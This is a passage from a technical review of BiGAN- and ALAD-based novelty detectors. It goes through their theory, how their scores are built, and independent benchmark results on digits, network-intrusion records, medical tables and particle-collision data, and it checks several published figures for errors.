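For a pair three times as common among the encoder's pairs as among the generator's, D* is 0.75.

Substituting D* into V gives 2 × JS − log 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. JS is zero only when the distributions are identical. The best encoder and generator therefore make their pairs indistinguishable, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every pair.

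The encoder and generator must therefore invert each other. Suppose the encoder gives a picture of a 7 a code that the generator turns into a 3. The generator will never pair that code with a 7, so a perfect discriminator can identify the pair as the encoder's and output 1. The discriminator will be unable to tell the two networks' pairs apart only if every picture's code decodes into that same picture. Donahue and colleagues prove that at the optimum G(E(x)) = x for almost every real input, and E(G(z)) = z for almost every code drawn in training.

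The proof covers only the training distribution of inputs and codes. An unseen input x′ paired with its code E(x′) may have zero density under both distributions, which makes the formula for D* 0/0 and any output equally correct. The theory also does not determine G(E(x′)), which could be a typical seen input or a faithful copy of x′. If a BiGAN detects unseen inputs, it does so because of how its networks happen to behave outside their training data.

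A perfectly trained BiGAN might even be a poor detector. Its discriminator would output 1/2 for all seen inputs, but its output for unseen inputs could be above or below that. Donahue and colleagues note that once the generator of an ordinary GAN is perfect, the discriminator could ignore its input and would then have no meaningful internal features. A score based on the discriminator seems to work only if the generator still makes some mistakes.

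In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, which Donahue and colleagues say "might never be reached". Their encoder and generator were approximate inverses on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, and the copies of the photographs were visibly imperfect. Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using BiGAN and MDL* that a BiGAN's reconstruction error can be large for seen and unseen data alike. A variational autoencoder and an adversarial autoencoder made much closer copies. Abolfazli and colleagues still preferred the BiGAN because their method needs codes that follow a bell curve, and the BiGAN's codes came closest.

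The training objective may explain the poor copies. An autoencoder's loss is lower for a nearly right copy than for a poor one. Donahue and colleagues show that a BiGAN with a perfect discriminator is equivalent to an autoencoder whose loss treats all inexact copies as equally wrong. A real discriminator is less strict, but no part of the objective measures the distance between an input and its copy. Training therefore never directly reduces the distance that later serves as a novelty score.

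### One score from two terms

Zenati and colleagues score an input x by

A(x) = αL_G(x) + (1 − α)L_D(x), with α = 0.9

The pixel term, L_G, is the sum of the absolute differences between x and its copy G(E(x)). Computing the copy takes one pass through the encoder and one through the generator, so no search is needed.

The discriminator term, L_D, comes in two forms. The first is −log D(x, E(x)), where D(x, E(x)) is the discriminator's output for the pair (x, E(x)). An output of 0.9 gives 0.11, an output of 0.5 gives 0.69 and an output of 0.01 gives 4.6. The second form, feature matching, runs both (x, E(x)) and (G(E(x)), E(x)) through the discriminator and adds up the absolute differences between their activations in the layer just before the output.

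With α at 0.9, the pixel term might seem to account for 90% of the score's decisions. An invented example shows why it need not:

| Input | L_G | L_D | 0.9 × L_G | 0.1 × L_D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 60 | 40 | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Unseen | 70 | 200 | 63 | 20 | 83 |

The unseen input scores 25 points higher, and L_D contributes 16 of those points. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies between inputs, and L_D varies far more here.

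The score also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Zenati and colleagues scaled them to lie between −1 and 1. Scaling them from 0 to 1 instead would halve every pixel difference. If L_D stayed the same, the two scores would become 31 and 51.5, and L_D would account for 16 of the 20.5 points between them.

The two forms of L_D also differ greatly in size. A digit has 784 pixels, so an average error of 0.1 per pixel makes L_G about 78 and adds about 71 points to the score. If the discriminator's output falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the verdict form adds less than half a point. For digits, a score that uses the verdict form is therefore nearly the same as the pixel term alone, unless the output is extremely close to zero.

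The same weight of 0.9 was thus carried over from faces to retinas, then to digits and network records, although the terms differ in size in each case. Dividing each term by its typical spread on held-out seen data before combining them would make the weight easier to interpret and require no unseen inputs.

### Digits held out in turn

For their first test, Zenati and colleagues treated each of the ten MNIST digits in turn as the unseen class. They trained the BiGAN on 80% of the images of the other nine digits and tested it on the remaining 20% plus every image of the held-out digit. If they used all 70,000 MNIST images, a little over a third of each test set came from the unseen class, so random guessing would have an AUPR of about 0.36.

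Zenati and colleagues published the results as a chart with error bars from three random seeds, but didn't give the underlying numbers. The BiGAN did better than AnoGAN and much better than a variational autoencoder. The comparison with AnoGAN is fairer because they ran both methods themselves and matched the networks and settings as far as they could. They copied the variational autoencoder's figures from a 2015 paper by An and Cho, so some of its gap with the BiGAN could come from differences in network design or in how the data were split.

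Feature matching did better than the discriminator's verdict on the digits. Zenati and colleagues take this as a sign that the discriminator's internal features are informative. The result fits that reading, but given the sizes of the terms, the experiment may have compared pixel error plus feature error with little more than pixel error. They did not report how well either term does alone.

The gain in speed is much clearer. For a batch of digits, AnoGAN took 6.7 seconds with the verdict and 7.3 seconds with feature matching, while the BiGAN took 8 and 9.4 milliseconds. On network records, the BiGAN was about 950 times faster with the verdict and about 660 times faster with feature matching. Such large speedups are expected, since each of AnoGAN's 500 steps runs the networks forwards and then backwards to find the gradient.

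### Attacks as the normal class

The second test used KDD99, a set of network connection records from a 1999 competition to build an intrusion detector. Zenati and colleagues used the common 10% version. Each record has 41 fields, such as the protocol and the number of bytes sent. Seven of the fields are categorical, and giving each possible category its own 0-or-1 value turns a record into 121 numbers.

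Attacks make up about four fifths of these records. Zenati and colleagues followed earlier papers in treating the attacks as normal and the ordinary traffic as the anomaly. They trained the BiGAN on the attacks in one half of the data, then flagged the highest-scoring 20% of records in the other half. The test measures how well a detector trained on attacks can pick out ordinary traffic. A security team has the opposite problem, because it has plenty of ordinary traffic and needs to catch attacks that nobody has recorded.

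The figures after ± are spreads over ten runs:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.746 | 0.852 | 0.795 |
| DAGMM | 0.930 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| AnoGAN, verdict | 0.779 ± 0.125 | 0.791 ± 0.119 | 0.785 ± 0.118 |
| AnoGAN, feature matching | 0.879 ± 0.034 | 0.830 ± 0.035 | 0.887 ± 0.034 |
| BiGAN, feature matching | 0.870 ± 0.113 | 0.952 ± 0.022 | 0.906 ± 0.069 |
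| BiGAN, verdict | 0.920 ± 0.074 | 0.958 ± 0.010 | 0.937 ± 0.044 |

The strongest rival, DAGMM, comes from *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. It trains an autoencoder together with a density model, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the autoencoder's codes and reconstruction errors. Zenati and colleagues copied the figures for DAGMM and the support vector machine from earlier papers. The best BiGAN beats DAGMM by 0.0003, a negligible margin next to a spread of 0.044. They call their method state of the art on KDD99, but the table supports only a tie with DAGMM.

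The verdict did better than feature matching here, the reverse of the result on digits. If the spreads are standard deviations, though, the gap of 0.031 is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance. In AnoGAN's results on the same records, feature matching did much better than the verdict. The tests on digits and network traffic therefore give no general reason to prefer one form of L_D.

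Zenati and colleagues report an F1 of 0.8865 for AnoGAN with feature matching, which cannot be right. F1 is never higher than the average of precision and recall, whether for a single run or averaged over ten. The reported precision of 0.8786 and recall of 0.8297 average 0.854, and their harmonic mean is 0.853.

The recall printed for AnoGAN with feature matching is probably a misprint for 0.8927, with two digits swapped. Recall divided by precision equals the number of records flagged divided by the number of unseen records, so the ratio should be the same for every detector that flags a fifth of the same data. It is 1.016 for DAGMM and for AnoGAN with the verdict. Multiplying the feature-matching version's precision of 0.8786 by this ratio gives a recall of 0.892 and an F1 of 0.885, which is very close to the printed F1.

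The same check gives the BiGAN ratios of 1.04 with the verdict and 1.09 with feature matching so, oddly, it seems to have flagged well over a fifth of the records in at least some runs. KDD99 contains many duplicate records, which have identical scores. If a large group of duplicates falls exactly at the threshold, the detector may flag the whole group. This would also explain why the precision of feature matching varied so much between runs while its recall hardly changed.

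Categorical features also cause difficulty. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that the model does not directly apply to discrete data, because training requires small, gradual changes to the generator's output. Encoding categories as numbers gets round this, but it probably gives the discriminator an easy way to tell real records from generated ones. In a real record exactly one protocol has the value 1 and the rest have 0, whereas the generator can produce 0.7 for one and 0.3 for another. A discriminator that relies on this difference learns to recognise real records in general, including unseen ones.

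### A repeat with the code corrected

Di Mattia and colleagues rebuilt the BiGAN detector a year later and got an F1 of 0.949 on KDD99, with a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.956. This F1 is the best of many runs with different training losses, so it doesn't show that the original figure was too low. GANomaly, a newer design that compares the encoding of an input with the encoding of its reconstruction, reached 0.836 in their tests.

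While rebuilding the detector, Di Mattia and colleagues noticed that the published code for the image encoder had no activation function after its first layer. Without one, the encoder's first two layers can do no more than a single linear layer. They considered this a fault and added the function, but were surprised to find that the results on digits and clothing got worse. They had also changed their test procedure between the two versions, so the activation function may not be the only cause.

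### Later BiGANs for intrusion detection

Flagging the top 20% works in a benchmark because the experimenters know the share of unseen records. *Efficient GAN-based method for cyber-intrusion detection* (2019) states that its detector, also a BiGAN tested on KDD99, needs the percentage of intrusions before testing. The detector then flags that percentage of records. For live traffic, the paper proposes scoring many known intrusions and choosing a threshold from the results. This is practical, but the threshold then depends on old attacks, and new ones may score differently.

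Xu, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Bidirectional GAN-Based One-Class Classifier for Network Intrusion Detection*, made two larger changes. They found that the discriminator tends to learn too quickly on network data, so they updated the encoder and generator five times for each discriminator update. They also replaced the combined score with the discriminator's output alone for the pair (x, E(x)), flagging a record if the estimated probability that the pair came from the generator is above 0.5.

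The BiGAN detector was trained on ordinary traffic, which is closer to actual use, and tested on NSL-KDD, a revision of KDD99 without the duplicate records. The F1 was 0.927 and the AUROC 0.953. The detector missed 153 of 12,833 attacks, but it raised false alarms on 1,849 of 9,711 ordinary connections (19%). The F1 looks high partly because more than half of the test records are attacks, so flagging every record would give an F1 of 0.73.

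The theory also gives little support for a threshold of 0.5. In a perfectly trained BiGAN, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair from the seen data, so ordinary traffic would fall exactly on the threshold. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks get unusual codes and therefore outputs close to 1. Their network may behave this way, but the training objective doesn't require it.

Their table of rival methods mixes results on KDD99 with results on NSL-KDD. It repeats AnoGAN's impossible F1 and lists the 2019 BiGAN at 0.940, above their own 0.927, even though they describe their model as the best of the group. It also includes a 2020 BiGAN by Kaplan and Alptekin, who added an autoencoder-style training step to stabilize training and used the discriminator's output to detect anomalies. That model's recall on KDD99 was 0.994, but its precision was only 0.836. These comparisons can't show which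 version is better, because the datasets and the rules for setting the threshold differ.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that NSL-KDD does not represent existing networks perfectly, and say that researchers use it for lack of public alternatives. Its duplicates have been removed, but its records still date from the 1990s. *An enhanced BiGAN architecture for network intrusion detection*, by Arafah, Phillips and colleagues, also uses NSL-KDD. It combines an autoencoder with a GAN that generates synthetic attacks to make up for the shortage of real ones in the training data. Because the method trains on examples of attacks, its task differs from novelty detection.

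More recent work uses newer traffic and returns to reconstruction error. In *NetVAD*, Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026) tested their detector on ToN-IoT and IoT-23, two collections of traffic from internet-connected devices. The detector first passes traffic through a large model that was already trained on network data and whose weights stay fixed. A variational autoencoder, trained only on harmless traffic, then reconstructs that model's output, and a large reconstruction error signals an attack.

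On ToN-IoT, the F1 score was 98% over all records and 96% averaged over classes, at a false-alarm rate that Fürst and colleagues consider workable. They calibrated the system with labelled data, so these figures depend on having some known attacks. Performance fell when they removed the large-scale pre-training. A specialised decoder was also necessary, because it modelled harmless traffic more precisely and gave attacks a higher reconstruction error.

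## Four scores read from one trained model

The first BiGAN score added a discriminator term to a pixel term, and its experiments never measured either term alone. Later in 2018, several of the same researchers ran a more informative test in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Romain and colleagues, 2018). They extended the BiGAN into a model called ALAD and computed four novelty scores from it. The scores share the same weights and reconstructions, so any difference in detection comes from the score. Such tests are still not routine. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists analysis by component, alongside end-to-end analysis, among the improvements the field needs.

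### Two more discriminators

A score that compares inputs with their copies needs a model that copies seen inputs well, but a BiGAN often doesn't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) explain one reason in *ALICE* with a toy example that has two equally common inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two equally common codes, z₁ and z₂. Suppose the encoder gives x₁ the code z₁ with probability δ and z₂ otherwise, and does the opposite for x₂. The generator maps codes back to inputs with the same probabilities. The encoder's pairs and the generator's pairs then have the same distribution for every value of δ, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart and the BiGAN's objective is at its optimum. But an input comes back as itself with probability δ² + (1 − δ)², which is 1 when δ is 0 or 1 and only one half when δ is 0.5.

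This example depends on a partly random encoder and generator, but ALAD's are deterministic. Donahue and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained BiGAN with deterministic networks copies its inputs. Zenati and colleagues worry that, in practice, training may never reach the optimum, and G(E(x)) may then be far from x.

They therefore borrow a second discriminator, D_xx, from Li and colleagues. Its "real" examples pair an input with itself, (x, x), and its "fake" examples pair the input with its copy, (x, G(E(x))). The encoder and generator train to make the fake pairs pass for real ones, and they can succeed completely only by copying x exactly. The pairing is essential because if D_xx received the copy alone, any realistic image would pass as real, including a picture of some other digit. Li and colleagues prefer a discriminator to a direct penalty on pixel differences because squared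 pixel penalties tend to make generated images blurry.

A third discriminator, D_zz, does the same for codes by learning to distinguish (z, z) from (z, E(G(z))). This pushes the encoder to recover the code used to generate each input. ALAD's training objective is the unweighted sum of the three discriminators' objectives.

ALAD also uses spectral normalization to stabilize training. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) defines this as rescaling each layer's weights so that multiplying by them never enlarges the difference between two inputs. Zenati and colleagues found that it helped in the encoder as well as in the discriminators.

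### What each score measures

With x̂ for the copy G(E(x)), the four scores are:

- L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between x and x̂.
- L2 error, the ordinary straight-line distance between x and x̂.
- Discriminator output, log D_xx(x, x̂).
- Discriminator features, the sum of the absolute differences between D_xx's activations for (x, x) and for (x, x̂), in the layer just before its output.

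ALAD's own score is the last one, which has no pixel term and no weight to choose. The printed formula for the output score seems to lack a minus sign. D_xx is trained to give high outputs when an input is paired with itself and low outputs when it is paired with a copy, so log D_xx should fall as the copy gets worse, whereas a novelty score should rise. The output score did well on network records, which suggests that the experiments used the right sign.

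The output and the features come from the same network, but the output keeps much less information. D_xx computes its output from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. Suppose replacing the second x with x̂ raises one activation by 3 and lowers another, equally weighted, by 3. The changes cancel and the output stays the same, while the feature score is 6. The feature score also compares each input with its own perfect copy, (x, x). The output score lacks this comparison, so any property of x that affects the output also affects the score, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the copy.

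### Does the output go flat?

Zenati and colleagues give a different reason for preferring features. If training succeeds completely, the model copies seen inputs exactly, so the pairs (x, x) and (x, x̂) are identical. D_xx then cannot distinguish them, so its output would be uninformative as a novelty score.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a score that is the same for every seen input still works if unseen inputs score higher. The difficulty, as with the BiGAN's original discriminator, is that the optimum doesn't determine the output for unseen inputs. The feature score is safer in this respect because it is zero for a perfect copy and never negative, so an unseen input can tie with a perfectly copied seen input but never score below it.

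The output may also be uninformative well before training succeeds. To separate (x, x) from (x, x̂), an ideal discriminator only needs to check whether the two halves are identical. It would give a copy with one slightly wrong pixel the same score as a copy of the wrong object. Real discriminators are less strict, but D_xx isn't trained to rank bad copies by how bad they are.

*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) had already made the convergence argument about the discriminator of an ordinary GAN. Early in training, the generator produces near-random samples, which serve as weak examples of anomalies. As the samples improve, the discriminator's boundary tightens around the seen data. Once the samples match the seen data, the discriminator's output tends to 1/2 everywhere and detection gets worse. The paper proposes changing how the generator is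 trained so that it keeps producing abnormal samples.

*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) replies that a GAN trains on a finite set of examples rather than a smooth distribution, so even after training converges, its discriminator can give high outputs to the training examples and low outputs to samples far from them. This is a fair objection to the idea that the output must become the same for every input, but a discriminator that favours its own training examples might also give low outputs to held-out seen inputs and so raise false alarms.

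A separate criticism applies at any stage of training. According to *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018), a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble something its generator produced during training. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) calls this the common critique of discriminator scores. It seems to apply to D_xx too, because D_xx trains only on seen inputs and their copies, and the copy of an unseen input may contain kinds of errors that were absent from those copies.

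### The four scores compared

Zenati and colleagues ran the comparison on four datasets. Two are tables of measurements. KDD99 contains connection records, again with attacks as the normal class, and Arrhythmia contains 452 medical records, about 15% of them abnormal, with 274 measurements each. The other two, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), are sets of small images. On the images they ran a one-class test for each of the ten classes, with the other nine as unseen inputs, and averaged the results.

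| Score | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) | SVHN (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.950 ± 0.002 | 0.515 ± 0.021 | 0.575 ± 0.027 | 0.607 ± 0.120 |
| L2 error | 0.939 ± 0.016 | 0.467 ± 0.021 | 0.583 ± 0.020 | 0.601 ± 0.109 |
| L1 error | 0.919 ± 0.063 | 0.473 ± 0.026 | 0.578 ± 0.020 | 0.607 ± 0.101 |
| Output | 0.929 ± 0.017 | 0.382 ± 0.086 | 0.504 ± 0.019 | 0.540 ± 0.078 |

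The feature score did best on both tabular datasets. On KDD99 it also varied much less from run to run, which may matter more in practice than its 0.011 lead over L2 error.

The larger gain on Arrhythmia amounts to very few records. ALAD's precision of 0.500 and recall of 0.531 fit a test set with 32 abnormal records in which it flagged 34 records, 17 of them correctly. By the same arithmetic, L1 error found 15.6 abnormal records on average, L2 error 15.4 and the output 12.6. A different choice of test records could easily change the count by one or two. Zenati and colleagues also did not rescale the Arrhythmia measurements. Those with large values would then dominate the L1 and L2 errors, whereas a discriminator can learn to weight its inputs, so rescaling might have closed part of the gap.

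On images, the feature score had no real advantage. Both plain errors scored slightly higher on SVHN, and the feature score beat L1 error by only 0.0006 on CIFAR-10. The output score was close to guessing on SVHN and not much better on CIFAR-10. All the image figures are low, and detectors that use features from large pretrained networks now do far better.

These results are only indirect evidence about the discriminator term in the first BiGAN score, because the comparison leaves out the discriminator that produced it, which judges an input together with its code. They do show that a discriminator's features can be useful even when its output is nearly worthless.

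The output doesn't always come last. Dehghanian, Saravani and colleagues (2023), in *Spot The Odd One Out*, computed the same four scores on a modified ALAD. On Arrhythmia, the output had an F1 of 0.576, L1 and L2 error each had 0.364, and features had 0.242, nearly the reverse of the original order. On CIFAR-10, the four scores were almost equal, between 0.629 and 0.634. Their tables need some caution because they list three different F1 values for the modified model on KDD99 (0.954, 0.921 and 0.631) under what appear to be the same settings. Even so, the ranking of the four scores on small tabular datasets seems to depend on details of the model.

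### Testing the headline claims

Zenati and colleagues describe ALAD as state of the art on a range of image and tabular datasets. They removed spectral normalization and D_zz, separately and together, to find out what each contributed. The baseline in their table already has D_xx.

| Model | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) | SVHN (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.955 | 0.491 | 0.519 | 0.570 |
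| With D_zz | 0.951 | 0.512 | 0.529 | 0.536 |
| With spectral normalization | 0.949 | 0.515 | 0.551 | 0.599 |
| With both (full ALAD) | 0.950 | 0.497 | 0.575 | 0.607 |

The baseline did best on KDD99, though its lead was smaller than its own spread of 0.007. The additions helped most on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, adding D_zz alone made detection worse.

The Arrhythmia column doesn't agree with the headline result. Zenati and colleagues report an F1 of 0.515 for ALAD, with a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.531. Those figures match the model without D_zz, while the full model reached an F1 of only 0.497. Either the headline result comes from the smaller model or the labels of two rows are swapped. This affects one of the paper's claims, because an F1 of 0.515 beats the 0.498 of DAGMM, the strongest deep rival, while 0.497 only about equals it. The Arrhythmia results for the four scores probably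 come from the smaller model too, but all four were still computed on the same model.

Isolation Forest, an older method, did better than either version, with an F1 of 0.530. It splits the data at random and treats records that separate from the rest after few splits as anomalies. Zenati and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest that deep networks had too little training data. Isolation Forest found 17.5 abnormal records on average, against 17 for the headline figure, so the test can't show which method is better, but it also gives no reason to choose the far more complicated one.

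On CIFAR-10, ALAD led the best rival by only 0.0001. On SVHN the lead was clearer, with ALAD scoring 0.575 and AnoGAN 0.541. ALAD was also much faster than AnoGAN, scoring a batch of 32 images in about 10 milliseconds, while AnoGAN needed more than 10 seconds.

An independent comparison was less favourable. Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, tested ALAD and eleven other methods under one protocol. They trained each method on half of the normal data, put every anomaly in the test set, and used the threshold that gave the best F1. That threshold depends on the test labels, so the figures are optimistic for all methods. These are the F1 scores for ALAD and for a plain autoencoder that uses reconstruction error:

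| Dataset | ALAD | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.921 | 0.961 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (newer network traffic) | 0.590 | 0.715 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.574 | 0.615 |
| Thyroid (medical records) | 0.686 | 0.590 |

The plain autoencoder won on three of the five datasets. ALAD's win on Thyroid depends on the measure, because the autoencoder had the higher AUROC there (0.951 against ALAD's 0.857). Alvarez and colleagues conclude that ALAD doesn't stand out from other reconstruction methods, as expected given that it is built around reconstruction. Nearly every method scored above 0.9 on KDD99, so they consider it easy enough that it should serve only as a basic check.

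Their results also cast doubt on the figures that Zenati and colleagues copied from earlier papers. The ALAD paper lists an F1 of 0.458 for the one-class support vector machine on Arrhythmia, but with tuned settings the same method reached 0.635 in the new comparison and beat ALAD.

ALAD's tests on tabular data seem to have left out half of the anomalies, as its rivals' tests did. Another criticism by Alvarez and colleagues, that the ALAD paper tested on all the anomalies, therefore looks mistaken. Arrhythmia contains 66 abnormal records, but ALAD's precision and recall point to a test set with 32. On KDD99, too, the ratio of recall to precision fits a test set with the original share of anomalies.

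### Why "3" and "automobile" went wrong

ALAD did badly on SVHN when the normal class was the digit 3, and on CIFAR-10 when it was automobiles. Zenati and colleagues looked at the copies to find out why. With 3 as the normal class, copies of other digits tended to look like 3s, as intended. But a 2 or a 5 already shares much of its shape with a 3, so its copy was still fairly close to the original. Similarly, copies of trucks and ships looked like cars but were still fairly close to the originals.

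A model can pull every input towards the seen data, as intended, and still fail to flag unseen inputs that are close to that data. The error is at most the distance from the input to the seen example that the model turns it into, and for these inputs that distance is small.

Similar classes probably don't account for the whole failure on cars. Zenati and colleagues published the results for single classes only as a chart, but Dehghanian and colleagues retrained ALAD and reported an AUROC of 0.457 for cars, which is worse than guessing. Trucks and ships are only two of the nine unseen classes in that test. Even if each of them had an AUROC as low as 0.3, ALAD's average AUROC for telling cars from the other seven classes, which include birds, frogs and deer, would be only 0.50, no better than guessing.

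Similarity is also a poor explanation for the horse and deer results. The resemblance is the same in both directions, but the AUROC was 0.448 with horses as the normal class and 0.727 with deer. The cause may be that some classes are harder to copy than others. If photographs of cars and horses contain more detail than most, their errors will be high and simpler unseen photographs will score below them. This would be the complexity bias that also affects autoencoders, though neither group tested for it. The failure was milder on SVHN, where the digit 3 had the lowest AUROC, 0.538, but no digit exceeded 0.628.

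Dehghanian and colleagues tried to correct the problem by also training on random noise images. The BiGAN's original discriminator learns to reject each noise image paired with its code, while the encoder learns to give the noise a code like those of seen inputs. The generator should then turn even very strange inputs into something familiar. The researchers also added a fourth discriminator, which evaluates the input, its copy and both their codes together, and computed the novelty score from that discriminator's features.

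With these changes, the AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 for cars, from 0.448 to 0.596 for horses and from 0.432 to 0.576 for trucks, but fell from 0.734 to 0.705 for ships. The average over the ten classes rose from 0.593 to 0.657. Plain L1 error on the modified model gave an average of 0.634, so most of the improvement came from changing how the model reconstructs images, and the rest from the new score. One example shows a dog that the model reconstructed as a car.

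## Particle collisions and tabular data: rival scores under one protocol

The people who invent a method usually know best how to tune it, so its first published results tend to overstate how well it performs. Several outside teams have since tested ALAD, autoencoders and many other detectors on the same data. Some of these teams were physicists, who need far fewer false alarms than most benchmarks allow.

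### One false alarm in 100,000 collisions

Proton beams cross inside the Large Hadron Collider every 25 nanoseconds. Storing the data from every crossing, or "event", would take on the order of 10 terabytes a second, so a filter called the trigger selects events in real time. It keeps those that match patterns physicists specified in advance, and may discard events with traces of a particle nobody predicted. A novelty score could help keep some of those events, but its false-alarm rate would have to be tiny because almost every event is ordinary.

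Knapp, Cerri and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection on CMS Open Data*, tried ALAD on this problem. They trained it on 3.4 million simulated events from known processes, mostly the production of W bosons (59%) and of jets from quarks and gluons (34%). Each event consisted of 21 measurements, which became 39 numbers after encoding the categories. The unseen inputs were simulated events from four hypothetical particles:

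- a leptoquark that decays into a bottom quark and a tau, a heavy relative of the electron
- a neutral particle that decays into four leptons (the family that includes electrons, muons and taus)
- a neutral particle that decays into two taus
- a charged particle that decays into a tau and a neutrino

The competing method was a variational autoencoder that Cerri and others published in 2019 for the same events. Besides AUROC, Knapp and colleagues measured the share of each signal that a detector kept while letting through only one ordinary event in 100,000.

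ALAD did much better than the variational autoencoder on the four-lepton signal. The two methods performed about equally on the other three signals, and also overall at the one-in-100,000 rate. Knapp and colleagues published the results for individual signals only as curves. ALAD detected the four-lepton and tau-plus-neutrino signals more easily than the other two. Its four scores gave similar results, and the team used L1 error from then on.

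These results probably favour ALAD somewhat, because Knapp and colleagues adjusted its network sizes to do well on the same four signals. Their error estimate also covers only part of the uncertainty. They found negligible sampling error in the share of signal kept, but at one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary events, only about 34 of the 3.4 million ordinary events in the test set exceed the threshold. Chance alone would typically change that count by about six. ALAD did have a practical advantage, because the variational autoencoder had needed a heavily customised loss function to perform well.

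The second test used real collisions that the CMS experiment recorded in 2012. Knapp and colleagues treated the top quark as undiscovered and trained ALAD on all the selected events. About 4% of these contained top-quark pairs, so such events were rare in training but not unseen. The team then kept the roughly one event in 1,000 with the highest scores. According to labelled simulations, this raised the ratio of top-quark events to others by a factor of 20, which would make them nearly half of the events kept. These figures imply that the filter kept only 1% or 2% of all the top-quark events.

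The high-scoring events contained unusually many jets, especially from bottom quarks. Selecting events with at least six jets, two of them from bottom quarks, left far more events than known processes other than top-quark production could explain. Adding the top quark to the simulation removed the discrepancy. The experiment shows how a novelty score could lead physicists to a new particle, although this team knew what it was looking for. It didn't compare ALAD with another detector, so it can't show whether ALAD was better suited to this than an autoencoder.

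### Why AUROC can pick the wrong detector

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. The part of the curve below a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 can contribute at most 0.0001 to the area, so a detector's performance there has almost no effect on its AUROC.

One hypothetical detector gives a tenth of the unseen inputs higher scores than any seen input and scores the rest at random. Another ranks all the unseen inputs evenly among the highest-scoring fifth of the seen ones.

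| Detector | AUROC | Unseen inputs caught at 1 false alarm in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 10% |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.05% |

AUROC strongly favours the second detector, but the first would catch 200 times as many unseen inputs in a trigger.

The Thyroid results of Alvarez and colleagues show a milder reversal. The plain autoencoder had the higher AUROC, but ALAD had the higher AUPR (0.599 against 0.542), probably because it ranked fewer normal records near the top. A clinic that could follow up only a few patients might therefore prefer ALAD, but one that needed to catch nearly every case would probably prefer the autoencoder.

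### The Dark Machines challenge

Dark Machines, a collective of physicists and data scientists, ran a much larger test. *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 methods in more than 1,000 variants. The team simulated over a billion collisions from known physics and defined four overlapping selections of events, or channels, with between 20,000 and 8.5 million ordinary events each. The detectors trained on ordinary events and then had to find hypothetical particles, across 34 combinations of channel and signal.

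The main measure is based on how physicists claim discoveries. If they expect B ordinary events, chance typically changes the count by about √B, so S extra events stand out by S/√B. A detector that keeps a share ε_S of the signal and ε_B of the ordinary events multiplies this ratio by ε_S/√ε_B. Keeping 10% of the signal and one ordinary event in 10,000 multiplies it by ten. If the detector keeps the same share of ordinary events but only 1% of the signal, there is no gain, and keeping even less of the signal makes discovery harder.

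For each signal, Aarrestad and colleagues took the best improvement across channels and across false-alarm rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The table shows how this figure varied between signals. Its four ALAD rows come from a single trained model.

| Score | Worst signal | Median signal | Best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD, features | 0.19 | 2.85 | 14.63 |
| ALAD, L1 error | 0.03 | 1.06 | 28.27 |
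| ALAD, output | 0.22 | 1.04 | 38.17 |
| ALAD, L2 error | 0.17 | 0.91 | 21.49 |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.98 | 39.60 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.90 | 15.00 | 54.00 |

On the median signal, ALAD's feature score did much better than its other three scores and the simple autoencoder, but it was the weakest of the five on the easiest signal. A second ALAD model gave the same pattern, with a median of 2.20 for the feature score and between 1.06 and 1.40 for the others. However, the organisers had tried 96 variants of ALAD and selected the only two with a median above 2, both of which used the feature score. The other scores come from the same two models, so the comparison favours the feature score.

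The normalizing flow, a network that computes a probability density directly, did far better than any version of ALAD. ALAD did better at low false-alarm rates than expected from its AUROC. At one false alarm in 1,000, one version of ALAD was the only one of more than 1,000 detectors to detect some of every signal in every channel that contained it. At one in 10,000, every detector missed at least one signal entirely. The methods with the best AUROC were often not the best at these low false-alarm rates.

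Most detectors performed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, on signals where two new particles had similar masses. Their decays released little energy, so the events looked ordinary.

### A test set with hidden labels

With more than 1,000 variants, some will do well on a given set of signals by luck. The organisers therefore prepared a second, secret dataset that mixed ordinary events with signals, and added noise events as a further disguise. Participants couldn't see the labels, so they couldn't use them to choose settings. The 18 variants with a median improvement above 2 on the first dataset went on to the second, along with nine others for comparison.

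Only eight of the 18 again had a median above 2. Neither ALAD version was among them, nor was the normalizing flow that had led with 15.00. The new leader, which combined a flow with Deep SVDD, rose from 6.30 to 19.02. The simple autoencoder, included only for comparison, did relatively well, and its worst result on any signal was better than every other method's worst.

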